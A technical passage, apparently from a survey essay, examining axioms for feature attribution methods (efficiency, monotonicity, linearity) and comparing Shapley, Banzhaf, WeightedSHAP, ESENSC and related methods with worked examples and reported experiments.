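It tries about a dozen weightings for each input: the first contribution only, the last only, and ten members of the Beta family, including the Shapley value. It keeps the one with the lowest recovery error. This adds little computation because all the weightings use the same estimated contributions. On a fraud dataset, estimating the contributions took 20.7 seconds per input, and choosing the weights took another 0.18 seconds.

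#### Real datasets

Kwon and Zou then trained gradient-boosted trees on eight datasets, four with numerical outcomes (Boston house prices, airfoil noise, white wine and abalone) and four with yes-or-no outcomes (fraud, phonemes, wind and computer activity). They also tripled the number of features by adding columns correlated with the original ones but with no direct link to the outcome. Every method therefore had many irrelevant features that it could wrongly rank highly.

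WeightedSHAP had a lower recovery error than the Shapley value on all eight datasets. This was largely guaranteed, because the method chooses its weights to minimise this error and the Shapley value is one of the options. A better test is how well the top features predict the real outcomes. On the airfoil data, WeightedSHAP's first 10 features reached a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley order did not reach with any number of features. On the fraud data, its first 14 features reached an AUC of 0.995 (1 would mean that every fraudulent case scores above every honest one), while the Shapley order stayed below that with any number of features.

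These results support the claim that unequal weights can rank features better for a given purpose, but they do not identify one better set of weights. Kwon and Zou report in the appendix that no single attribution works best both when features are added and when they are removed, and they choose the weights separately for each test. They also acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a measure for evaluating attributions.

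#### Monotonicity is lost in the choice

Each weighting on the list is monotone, but WeightedSHAP as a whole is not, because a change in the model can make it switch to another weighting. Suppose v(1) = 10, v(2) = 1 and v(1, 2) = 5.32, with v = 0 when neither feature is present. If the published procedure tries the weightings in the order listed, it selects Beta(1, 32), which puts 32/33 of the weight on the last contribution, and feature 1 gets 4.49. If v(1, 2) then rises to 5.34, feature 1's first contribution stays at 10 and its last rises from 4.32 to 4.34. But now only the weighting that uses just the last contribution ranks the features best, so the procedure switches to it and feature 1's score falls to 4.34.

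The drop is small here, but Lundberg and colleagues rejected the Saabas method for this kind of failure. A user who wants monotonicity has to set the weights before looking at the model, and so loses the advantage of fitting them to each input.

### Data Banzhaf and noisy outputs

The Banzhaf value has fixed weights, and the argument for it concerns noise. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) studies the value of training data rather than features, so the players are training examples and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Training involves random choices, so the same S can give a different accuracy each time.

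To see how much this matters, they valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random seed for training. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.001 for last contributions, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

The explanation is how much weight each method puts on any single set. With ten examples, the Shapley value puts a tenth of an example's weight on the empty set and another tenth on the set of all nine others, so an error in the output for either set has a large effect. The Banzhaf value weights all 512 sets equally, so an error in any one output has little effect.

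Wang and Jia turn this into a theorem. They consider two examples whose contributions differ by at least τ on average at every set size, and ask how large a disturbance to v could reverse their order. They call the smallest such disturbance the safety margin. For n examples, it is

- τ for last contributions,
- τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k − 1)) for the Shapley value, with k running from 1 to n − 1,
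- τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value.

With ten examples, the safety margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 5.8τ for the Shapley value and 16τ for the Banzhaf value, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of examples. No semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia list as a limitation that the guarantee covers the worst possible disturbance, since ordinary training noise may be much less harmful.

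The practical gains were less uniform than one would expect from the correlations. When Wang and Jia trained models by sampling highly valued examples more often, the Banzhaf value led to higher accuracy than the Shapley value on 12 of 13 datasets and tied on the other. When they used the values to find mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value did better on eight datasets, worse on four and equally well on one. On the fraud data, the Shapley value had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms) of 0.65, against 0.47 for the Banzhaf value.

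#### From training examples to features

A feature attribution explains a model that already exists, so v(S) need not contain training noise. Software introduces noise when it estimates v(S) from a sample of cases, or the attribution from a sample of sets. The Banzhaf value also has an advantage when software samples sets. It is the average output with a feature minus the average output without it, so every model run helps to estimate every feature's value. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be estimated this way.

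The ranking itself may not change much. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, note that Banzhaf and Shapley values often rank the features of tree models similarly. With three features the rankings are always the same, because the two values differ by the same amount for every feature (0.25 in the insulin example).

### Dropping linearity as well

Semivalues are linear, so the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, argue that this property can harm rankings too. They judge a ranking by adding features from the highest score to the lowest and summing the model's outputs along the way, so a good ranking raises the output early. By random search, they found two four-player games where the Shapley ranking is the best possible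 for each game but the worst possible for their sum.

Their alternative starts from an additive function with a free constant, fitted to the outputs for all sets. They choose the function that minimises the sum of the errors raised to the power p, and use its slopes as attributions. With p = 2 this is ordinary least squares, which gives the Banzhaf value. A higher p penalises large errors more, and in the limit p = ∞ only the largest error counts. For the insulin model, p = 2 gives 1.25, 1.25 and 2.25, while p = ∞ gives 1.5, 1.5 and 2. (Several functions share the smallest possible maximum error of 0.75 units, and Li and colleagues then take the one whose slopes have the smallest sum of squares.)

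In a comparison of these methods on tree models for 12 datasets, the version with p = 5 scored higher than the Banzhaf value on 11. The largest gap was on the jannis dataset, with 27.27 against 24.53.

Li and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that experiments have also shown efficiency to be unfavourable. They tested the egalitarian least core, which is efficient but not linear. It divides the total so that no group of features falls too far short of what it produces alone. It beat the Banzhaf value on 5 of the 12 datasets and scored best of all the methods on two. At least in this experiment, giving up linearity seems to have helped more reliably than giving up efficiency.

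#### Two familiar words with other meanings

Li and colleagues list consistency and monotonicity among the axioms that their methods satisfy. They call a method consistent if, when a new feature adds the same amount c to every set, that feature gets a score of c and all other scores stay the same. This property is unrelated to whether an explanation remains valid when features are removed.

Monotonicity here means that a feature that never lowers the output must not get a negative score, and one that never raises it must not get a positive score. For a linear method, this implies monotonicity in Young's sense. The proof applies the rule to the difference between two models, a step that requires linearity.

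Suppose an update to the insulin model adds 3 units whenever B and C are both present. Signal A's four marginal contributions are still 0, 3, 1 and 1, so a monotone method must not change A's score. A's Banzhaf value stays at 1.25. The method with p = ∞ lowers A's score from 1.5 to 1, because the new interaction between B and C changes where the largest errors occur. Anyone who gives up efficiency to keep monotonicity therefore has to reject the p = ∞ method, however well it ranks features.

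### Keeping efficiency and changing the other axioms

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, make the opposite choice. They keep efficiency and relax other properties for the sake of speed. Their method uses only a feature's first and last contributions:

1. Average the feature's contribution to the empty set and its contribution to the set of all other features.
2. Work out how much of the total these averages leave over.
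3. Divide the remainder equally among the features for which at least one of the two contributions is not zero.

For the insulin model, step 1 gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. That leaves 1.5 of the 4 units, so each signal gets another 0.5, and the result is 1, 1 and 2, the same as the Shapley value. The method needs the model's output for only 2n + 2 sets of features, where n is the number of features. With three features that is all eight possible sets, but with thirty it is 62 out of more than a billion.

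Hiraki and colleagues prove that, with four or more features, ESENSC is the only method that satisfies five axioms. The first four require a method to be efficient, to give 0 to features that never change the output, to split interactions equally if the model has only pairwise interactions, and to depend on at most 2n + 2 outputs, where n is the number of features. The fifth is a weaker form of a property of the Shapley value. Under the Shapley value, if what two features add differs by the same amount in two models, their attributions also differ by the same amount in both. ESENSC guarantees this only when both features are among those that share the remainder, and the same features share it in both models.

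It also gives up continuity, since a tiny change in one output can add a feature to the group that shares the remainder. And because it is efficient and symmetric but differs from the Shapley value, Young's theorem suggests that it cannot be monotone. A small example confirms this. Let each of four features add 1 unit, so that each gets 1. Then let features 2, 3 and 4 produce 8 more units when all three are present:

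| | Feature 1 | Features 2, 3 and 4, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 1 | 1 | – |
| Last contribution | 1 | 9 | – |
| Average of the two | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| ESENSC | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 3.67 | 12 |

The averages exceed the total by 4, so the method subtracts 1 unit from every feature's average. Feature 1 still adds 1 unit to every set, but its attribution has dropped from 1 to 0.

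Only large interactions produce such differences. ESENSC equals the Shapley value in every model whose interactions involve at most two features. In tests on California house prices with neural networks and boosted trees, Hiraki and colleagues found that its attributions were close to those of exact SHAP in both size and order, and closer than KernelSHAP's. They could check this only for up to 16 features, because exact SHAP took too long beyond that. They warn that the method may understate interactions that appear only in sets of intermediate size.

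### When the axioms work against feature selection

People often use rankings to choose which features a model should include. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good choice and can lead to a bad one. In this setting, v(S) measures how well a model performs with the features in S, so the task differs from explaining a single output.

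The first example resembles a shared taxi. Player 3 lives furthest away and pays 10, and players 1 and 2 live on the way. A ride is worth 10 if player 3 is in the car, 7 if player 2 is there without player 3, and 3 if player 1 is alone. Only player 3 is needed to reach the maximum of 10, but the Shapley values of players 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 6.

In the second example, player 1 is worth nothing alone but raises any team to the maximum of 10. Players 2 and 3 are each worth 7 alone and 7 together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so selecting the two players with the highest values gives a team worth 7, while player 1 with either of the others would be worth 10.

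Fryer and colleagues link part of the problem to efficiency, which requires the attributions to add up to the worth of the full feature set, even when that set is not the goal. If the performance measure penalises complexity, a smaller set can be worth more than the full one, and the attributions then add up to less than the best achievable result.

However, dropping efficiency does not solve either example by itself:

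| | Shapley | Banzhaf | Last contribution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 1, 3, 6 | 0.75, 2.75, 5.75 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Player 1 completes any team | 2, 4, 4 | 2.25, 4.25, 4.25 | 3, 0, 0 |

The Banzhaf value is wrong in the same way as the Shapley value. Last contributions give the right answer in both cases, but they score each feature of "x₁ OR x₂" at 0, so someone relying on them would discard both.

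Changing the value function can help even when the axioms stay the same. In one simulation, Fryer and colleagues made an outcome Y equal to X₁ + X₂ + X₃ plus noise, and a fourth feature Z equal to the same sum plus separate noise. Z adds nothing once the other three are known. Ranking features by average absolute SHAP value put Z first, with 1.4 against 1.1 for each of the others. SAGE, which computes Shapley values for the reduction in a model's prediction error, gave Z a score of 1 and each of the others 4. SAGE satisfies efficiency just as SHAP does, and it did better in two of the three experiments in which Fryer and colleagues compared them. In the third, a version of the second example, both methods ranked player 1 last.

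### Scores that are not shares

Supporters of efficiency can reply that people will read attributions as shares whatever their designers intended. A doctor who sees Banzhaf values of 1.25, 1.25 and 2.25 next to a dose of 4 units may well ask why they add up to 4.75. Each value is meaningful as a difference between two average doses, but it would be wrong to say that C accounts for 2.25 of the 4 units.

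The obvious repair, rescaling the scores afterwards, breaks monotonicity. Multiplying them by 4/4.75 gives about 1.05, 1.05 and 1.89, which add up to 4 and keep the same order. But the multiplier depends on the whole model, so a feature's score can change even when its contributions don't. Suppose an update removes the 2 units that C adds on its own. The full dose falls to 2, and the Banzhaf values become 1.25, 1.25 and 0.25. Rescaled to add up to 2, they are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.18. Signal A's score has fallen from 1.05 to 0.91, although its contributions are the same as before.

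Rescaling also breaks linearity. The original model is the updated one plus a second model that only gives 2 units for C. C's rescaled scores in these two models are 0.18 and 2, which add up to 2.18, but its rescaled score in the original model is 1.89.

Rescaling can also badly distort the scores when positive and negative ones nearly cancel out. Hiraki and colleagues give examples in which each feature's first contribution is scaled so that the scores add up to the total. If v(1) = 10, v(2) = −9 and v(1, 2) = 15, the first contributions add up to 1, so the multiplier is 15 and the scores become 150 and −135. If v(1) = −3, v(2) = 2 and v(1, 2) = 1, the multiplier is −1, and the feature that lowers the output gets a positive score.

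Shifting every score by the same amount avoids these distortions. Subtracting 0.25 from each of the three Banzhaf values gives 1, 1 and 2, which are the Shapley values. But the shift also changes the scores of features that should get zero. If the insulin system also records a fourth signal but doesn't use it, the Banzhaf values are 1.25, 1.25, 2.25 and 0, and spreading the excess of 0.75 equally over all four gives the unused signal a score of −0.19.

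Young's theorem implies that any correction that makes the attributions add up to the required total for every model and treats interchangeable features alike either gives the Shapley value or is not monotone.

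## Whether an axiom can stand in for missing ground truth

Sundararajan and colleagues' argument for axioms shows, at most, that a method without efficiency is wrong about some model. It doesn't show that SHAP's numbers are right, which is what people who use SHAP want to know. Passing a test is evidence for a method only if wrong methods tend to fail it, and efficiency is very easy to satisfy. In the insulin example, even (4, 0, 0), which gives the whole dose to signal A, satisfies it.

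The other Shapley axioms narrow the choice to one method, but the uniqueness theorem shows only that if the correct attribution satisfies all the axioms, it is the Shapley value. It does not show that the correct attribution satisfies them. Van Batenburg, who corrected SHAP's uniqueness theorem, describes efficiency as a sort of normalisation that makes the values easier to interpret. That is a good reason to want efficiency, but it does not show that an attribution without it is incorrect.

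### Whether a correct attribution has to add up

In an additive model, the correct contributions add up to the difference in output, so efficiency is necessary. When features have joint effects, whether efficiency is necessary depends on the question. Suppose a machine runs only when two switches are both on. If we ask how much output we would lose by turning off each switch, the correct answer for each is all of it, so the two answers add up to twice the output. If we ask how to divide the output between the switches, the shares must add up to the output, but nothing about the machine determines what they are.

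A full account of the joint effects does add up. The insulin model's five non-zero dividends total 4, and anyone who accepts the value function has to accept them. The dispute is about how to reduce those five dividends to three attributions.

Efficient attributions can also hide the influence of features. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues give the function f = (x₁ − x₂)², with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 0 at both points, so efficient attributions must add up to 0. The two features are interchangeable, so a method that is also symmetric must give each of them 0. Yet setting either feature alone back to 0 raises the output to 1. The zeros correctly divide the total, but reading them as "no influence" is wrong for both features. Giving up efficiency is not enough to fix this, because the Banzhaf value,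 which is not efficient in general, also gives each feature 0 by averaging contributions of +1 and −1.

### Guessing a model's behaviour from its attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim avoid the missing ground truth by asking how the output changes when one feature of an input changes a little, a question that has a correct answer. Recourse depends on that answer, because someone seeking a better result needs to know which way to change a feature. Finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model ought to ignore, also depends on it.

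The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that raising it lowers the output. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the worst case among the models that fit the true hypothesis. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, while always rejecting the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the model.

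The theorem covers methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP with the plain average and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For all such methods, and any rule the user might follow,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

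#### Four models with one feature

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where efficiency alone fixes the attribution. Let the input be x = 2 and the baseline 0, so the attribution must be f(2) − f(0). The following models are invented for illustration, and each follows straight lines between the points shown:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at x = 2 |
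|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Raises the output |
| Rises, then falls | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Lowers the output |
| Rises, then stays flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Falls, then rises | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Raises the output |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond to a small increase in three different ways. The fourth is identical to the first for x ≥ 1, but its attribution is 0. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical trial study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, but the fourth model is a counterexample to that inference.

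The general proof uses the same trick:

1. Choose two behaviours to tell apart near the input, such as rising and falling.
2. For each, build a model that behaves that way near the input and follows a straight line further out. Choose the slope of that line so that the model's average output over the baseline equals its output at the input. By efficiency, the attribution is then 0.
3. If there are other features, let the model ignore them. By linearity, the attribution stays at 0.
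4. Both models now have the same attribution, so the user rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, which makes at most 1 in total.

The proof requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models that includes these bent lines, as ReLU networks do.

A worst case may not be typical of ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a follows a standard normal distribution. For the baselines they consider, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. One example is x² − x with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.6, so the attribution is −0.6, although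 the function is rising there.

#### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and picked 20 test cases. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the output. They checked how well the attributions predicted which direction was better and which features had the largest effects.

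SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better. These three methods use only the neighbourhood of the input, and none of them satisfies efficiency. On images, all of the methods were close to random. Doing without efficiency therefore helped on some tasks and made no difference on others.

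#### What the theorem leaves untouched

The theorem concerns one use of attributions. In the table above, an attribution of 2 means that the output is 2 units higher than at the baseline, which is correct, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt it. Users can still use SHAP to account for the difference between this patient's risk and the average risk. The theorem also does not apply if the user knows the model is simple. SHAP and Integrated Gradients recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP with the conditional average but have not proved one.

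They blame both the total that completeness imposes, which has little to do with local behaviour, and the baseline, which brings in the model's behaviour far from the input. The baseline alone seems to be enough to cause the failure. The models in the proof are additive, and in an additive model a feature's marginal contribution is the same whichever other features we keep, so every semivalue gives the same attribution as the Shapley value. A user who switches to the Banzhaf value with the same baseline gives up efficiency and still cannot tell the two models apart.

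Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task first and then looking for a method that addresses it directly. To test for a spurious feature, one can change it at random many times and check whether the output changes. If a real effect shows up in at least a fifth of the neighbourhood, ten tries will find it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and there are no false alarms. The number of model runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that finding more than 90% of real effects takes about 20,000 runs, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

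### Credit for features that do not matter

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and a series of later papers, Huang and Marques-Silva criticise the Shapley value on different grounds, comparing it with a standard taken from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) appeals to Occam's razor to justify leaving it out of the explanation.

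Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a very small example, a regression tree with two features that are each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If all four rows are equally likely, the average outputs are v(none) = 0.75, v(x₁) = 1, v(x₂) = 1.25 and v(both) = 1. Feature x₁ contributes +0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature x₂ contributes 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so the irrelevant feature receives all of the attribution, with a Shapley value of 0.25.

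The two features are independent, so correlated data cannot explain this result. It also occurs in other trees. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) replace the first two outputs with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. Then x₁ always scores 0 and x₂ scores α, which can be as large as we like. They find similar failures in classifiers with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and in smooth functions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports misleading scores for publicly available classifiers.

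Whether 0 and 0.25 are wrong depends on the question they are meant to answer. They correctly describe how learning each value shifts the expected output on average. But a loan applicant who reads them would conclude that x₂ decided the case, even though changing x₂ would not change the outcome.

#### The repair

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. In the example, v is 1 for x₁ alone and for both features together, and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this value function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter counts if joining a group turns it into a majority.

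However, the scores lose their units under the new value function. For the insulin patient, if each signal could be present or absent, only all three together guarantee a dose of 4 units. Each signal therefore gets ⅓, and the doctor no longer learns that C matters more than A or that the explanation concerns 4 units. The scores also can't be negative, so they don't show which features lower the output.

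For numerical outputs, someone also has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same. In the small tree, if a difference of 0.5 counts as no difference, then x₂ = 1 is sufficient too, and both features get ½. (The paper states a tolerance of 0.5 for this example but treats 1.5 and 1 as different.)

Checking sufficiency exactly is hard for large models, so Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, check it against a sample. A set of features is sufficient if every case in the sample that matches the input on those features has the same prediction as the input. They compared the resulting scores with those of the SHAP software on ten tables of data and on images of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings of the top features. This confirms that the two value functions measure different things. A comparison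 between two methods can't show which is right, though they regard the result as conclusive evidence against SHAP.

#### Efficiency or the value function

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function alone, and the example supports them. The repaired scores are still efficient, since they add up to 1, which is v(both) − v(none) under the new function. Efficiency would allow the answer they want even with the old value function, because adding x₁ first and x₂ second gives 0.25 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Dropping efficiency by switching to the Banzhaf value does not help, since it equals the Shapley value when there are two features. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) builds both Shapley and Banzhaf scores on the same logical foundation.

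Still, the example weakens the case for relying on axioms. The Shapley value has an axiom that seems to rule out credit for useless features, but it applies to the value function, not the model. Gevaert and Saeys point out that a variable the model never uses can still affect the value function, and they propose stating the axioms in terms of the model instead. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* describes the same problem for importance across a whole dataset. With a common value function based on predictive power, a feature is certain to score zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other features.

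### Starting from simple functions instead

Taimeskhanov and Garreau would give up all the usual axioms except linearity. One of their reasons is a theorem about smooth models. Suppose a method is efficient and linear, gives no credit to features the model ignores, and produces attributions that don't change too sharply when the model changes. Its attributions then equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is at most a multiple of the model's curvature. They conclude that the axioms push every method towards "gradient times input", a simple technique with known faults, such as highlighting the edges in a picture regardless of what the model has learned.

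The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because the remainder can be large. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, gradient times input attributes 1 to each feature, while the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients attribute ½ to each. The methods are sure to give similar attributions only when the model is nearly linear, where they ought to agree.

Their alternative starts with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. Once someone decides how to attribute these functions, linearity extends the decision to every continuous model. But that decision is as open as the choice of axioms was. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that it amounts to choosing how to weight the possible inputs, and that different weightings lead to different methods. To find the best weighting, they test whether attributions of linear models pick out the features with large coefficients. This test again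 requires a known answer, and the best weighting generally varies from model to model.

### Networks with a planted answer

When the right attribution for a real network is unknown, researchers can build a network for which it is known. Designing the data alone is not enough, because a network trained on it may solve the task in a way the designers did not intend. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects at the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that correctly ignored the centre would therefore have failed a test based on the design of the data.

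They therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. The main network looks at coloured patches on a plain background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. One group of units detects each colour, and later layers count the pixels. Every pixel in a patch counts equally, and the background doesn't count at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues then measured how well various attributions matched the pixels that count, with 0.5 out of 1 as the pass mark:

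- **Integrated Gradients** passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey with the colour value (20, 20, 20). It failed with pure black, (0, 0, 0), the usual default.
- **Occlusion**, which covers part of the picture and records the change in output, was just as sensitive to the baseline.
- **DeepSHAP**, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often confused those that count for a colour with those that count against it.
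- **LIME** passed or failed depending on the software that divided the picture into regions.

Integrated Gradients is efficient with either baseline but passed this test with only one. The right baseline also helped Occlusion, which is not efficient in general. Efficiency was therefore a poor predictor of whether a method would find the right pixels on this test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues present their planted-answer test as a sanity check, which can show that a method is bad but not that it is good. The planted answer is undisputed because the network only counts, so no pixel deserves more credit than another of the same colour. If a planted model has uneven joint effects, however, its designer has to decide how to divide them, and a method that divides them differently will fail.

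### Deletion and retraining tests

With a real network, researchers usually remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and see how far the output falls (deletion), or start from an empty input and add them (insertion). Zhang, Li and colleagues could measure how far the strangeness of the altered pictures distorts such tests, because they can build a network that behaves unpredictably when it meets unfamiliar colours. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and by the planted answer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

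| Test | Network reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | Network ignores unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N removes sets of pixels and compares the sum of their attributions with the change in output. Insertion did worst. Even under ideal conditions, its ranking agreed only modestly with the correct one, and with the unpredictable network the two were almost unrelated.

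This matters for the case against efficiency because much of the evidence that other semivalues rank features better comes from adding features in order and measuring how the output changes. The problem may be milder in those experiments, because they used tabular data rather than images and WeightedSHAP estimates an average prediction at each step instead of leaving missing features blank. However, the experiments had no planted ground truth against which to check their rankings.

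The tests also give inconsistent results. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues compared eight methods on six network designs and four datasets. The methods' ranking changed with the settings, although it was stable across stages of a single training run. Earlier proposals for more consistent testing did no better than the standard tests once the models and datasets were more varied.

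#### Retraining on what is left

A test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", is meant to avoid evaluating a network on unfamiliar inputs. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures how much accuracy drops. By this test, many popular methods were no better than a random ranking.

Cai and colleagues trace this result to a flaw in the test. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive attributions and leaves those with large negative ones, which can be just as informative. Suppose a network chooses between two kinds of bird and gives both the same score, so each has a probability of 50%. A patch of feathers then adds 1 to the score of the first and 2 to the score of the second. The probability of the first falls to 27%, so the patch gets a negative attribution for that bird even though it raised the bird's score.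 ROAR therefore leaves the patch in, and the new network learns to recognise the first bird by it.

Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. To save time, they also retrain only the last layer of the network. Using this test together with one that removes pixels by the absolute size of their attributions, they scored each method by the gap in accuracy between removing irrelevant pixels first and removing relevant pixels first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results were:

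| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients clearly outperformed SmoothGrad on ResNet50, a traditional convolutional network, but did clearly worse than SmoothGrad on SwinT, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suspect that effects cancelled out along the path from the baseline to the input, as in (x₁ − x₂)².

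In their smaller experiments, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to win because of its theoretical foundations, and they counted its win in favour of the new tests. This may be a reasonable way to choose a test, but a test chosen partly because it agrees with the axioms cannot provide independent evidence for them.

### The same doubt about consistency

Consistency across removals is no better a substitute for missing ground truth. In the four models with one feature, the surrogate that starts from f(0) and adds f(2) − f(0) when the feature is present matches the model with and without the feature. It is readable, efficient and consistent, with zero error. But it is identical for the first three models, so the user cannot learn from it whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Van Batenburg notes that Shapley values depend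 only on the outputs that removal produces. The same is true of any surrogate fitted to those outputs.

A consistent explanation also inherits a bad value function. For the small regression tree, the best additive fit to the four average outputs gives x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 0.25, so the irrelevant feature again gets all the credit. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact:

0.75 + 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂

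where x₁ and x₂ are now 1 if we keep the feature and 0 if we remove it. This formula is right for every set of kept features, and x₂ still has a larger weight of its own than x₁.

A correct list of contributions also need not stay the same when a feature disappears. In the insulin model, what A adds depends on the patient. A short list of numbers cannot be both consistent and efficient for every set of signals, and we have no ground truth for deciding which property to give up.

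Consistency has one practical advantage. Anyone who uses a single surrogate for every set can measure its interpretation error (the average distance between its outputs and the model's) without knowing the correct attribution.

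## Whether a better fit across removals is a better explanation

Methods built for consistency do very well on interpretation error, but the factor of 31.8 that Zhang and colleagues report for Harmonica overstates the advantage. The advantage matters only if people want an explanation that predicts the model's output when features are removed.

### Harmonica's results

Zhang and colleagues used single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDb) and 1,000 photographs (ImageNet). A convolutional network classified the text in both review datasets as positive or negative, and ResNet-101 classified the photographs. The removable features were words in SST-2, sentences in IMDb and 16 regions of each photograph in ImageNet.

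The collection of removals with radius r includes every version of the input with at most r features missing, and all versions count equally. For a picture with 16 features, radius 1 gives 17 versions, radius 2 gives 137, and no limit gives 65,536.

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce one number per feature. Integrated Hessians, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also produce one per pair, and Harmonica came in versions with pairs and with triples. The errors on ImageNet were:

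| Method | Largest possible number of terms | Radius 1 | Radius 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, triples | 697 | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.157 |
| Harmonica, pairs | 137 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.169 |
| Faith-Shap | 137 | 0.124 | 0.172 | 0.210 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 137 | 0.134 | 0.203 | 0.227 |
| SHAP | 17 | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0.312 |
| LIME | 17 | 0.242 | 0.235 | 0.326 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17 | 0.232 | 0.420 | 0.511 |
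| Integrated Hessians | 137 | 1.368 | 2.517 | 3.214 |

Harmonica's lead was clearer on IMDb. With no limit on removals, Harmonica with triples was off by 0.1 or more on 5% of the versions, compared with 20% for LIME and 58% for SHAP. On ImageNet the figures were 50%, 72% and 74%, so even the best formula often predicted the image classifier's output poorly.

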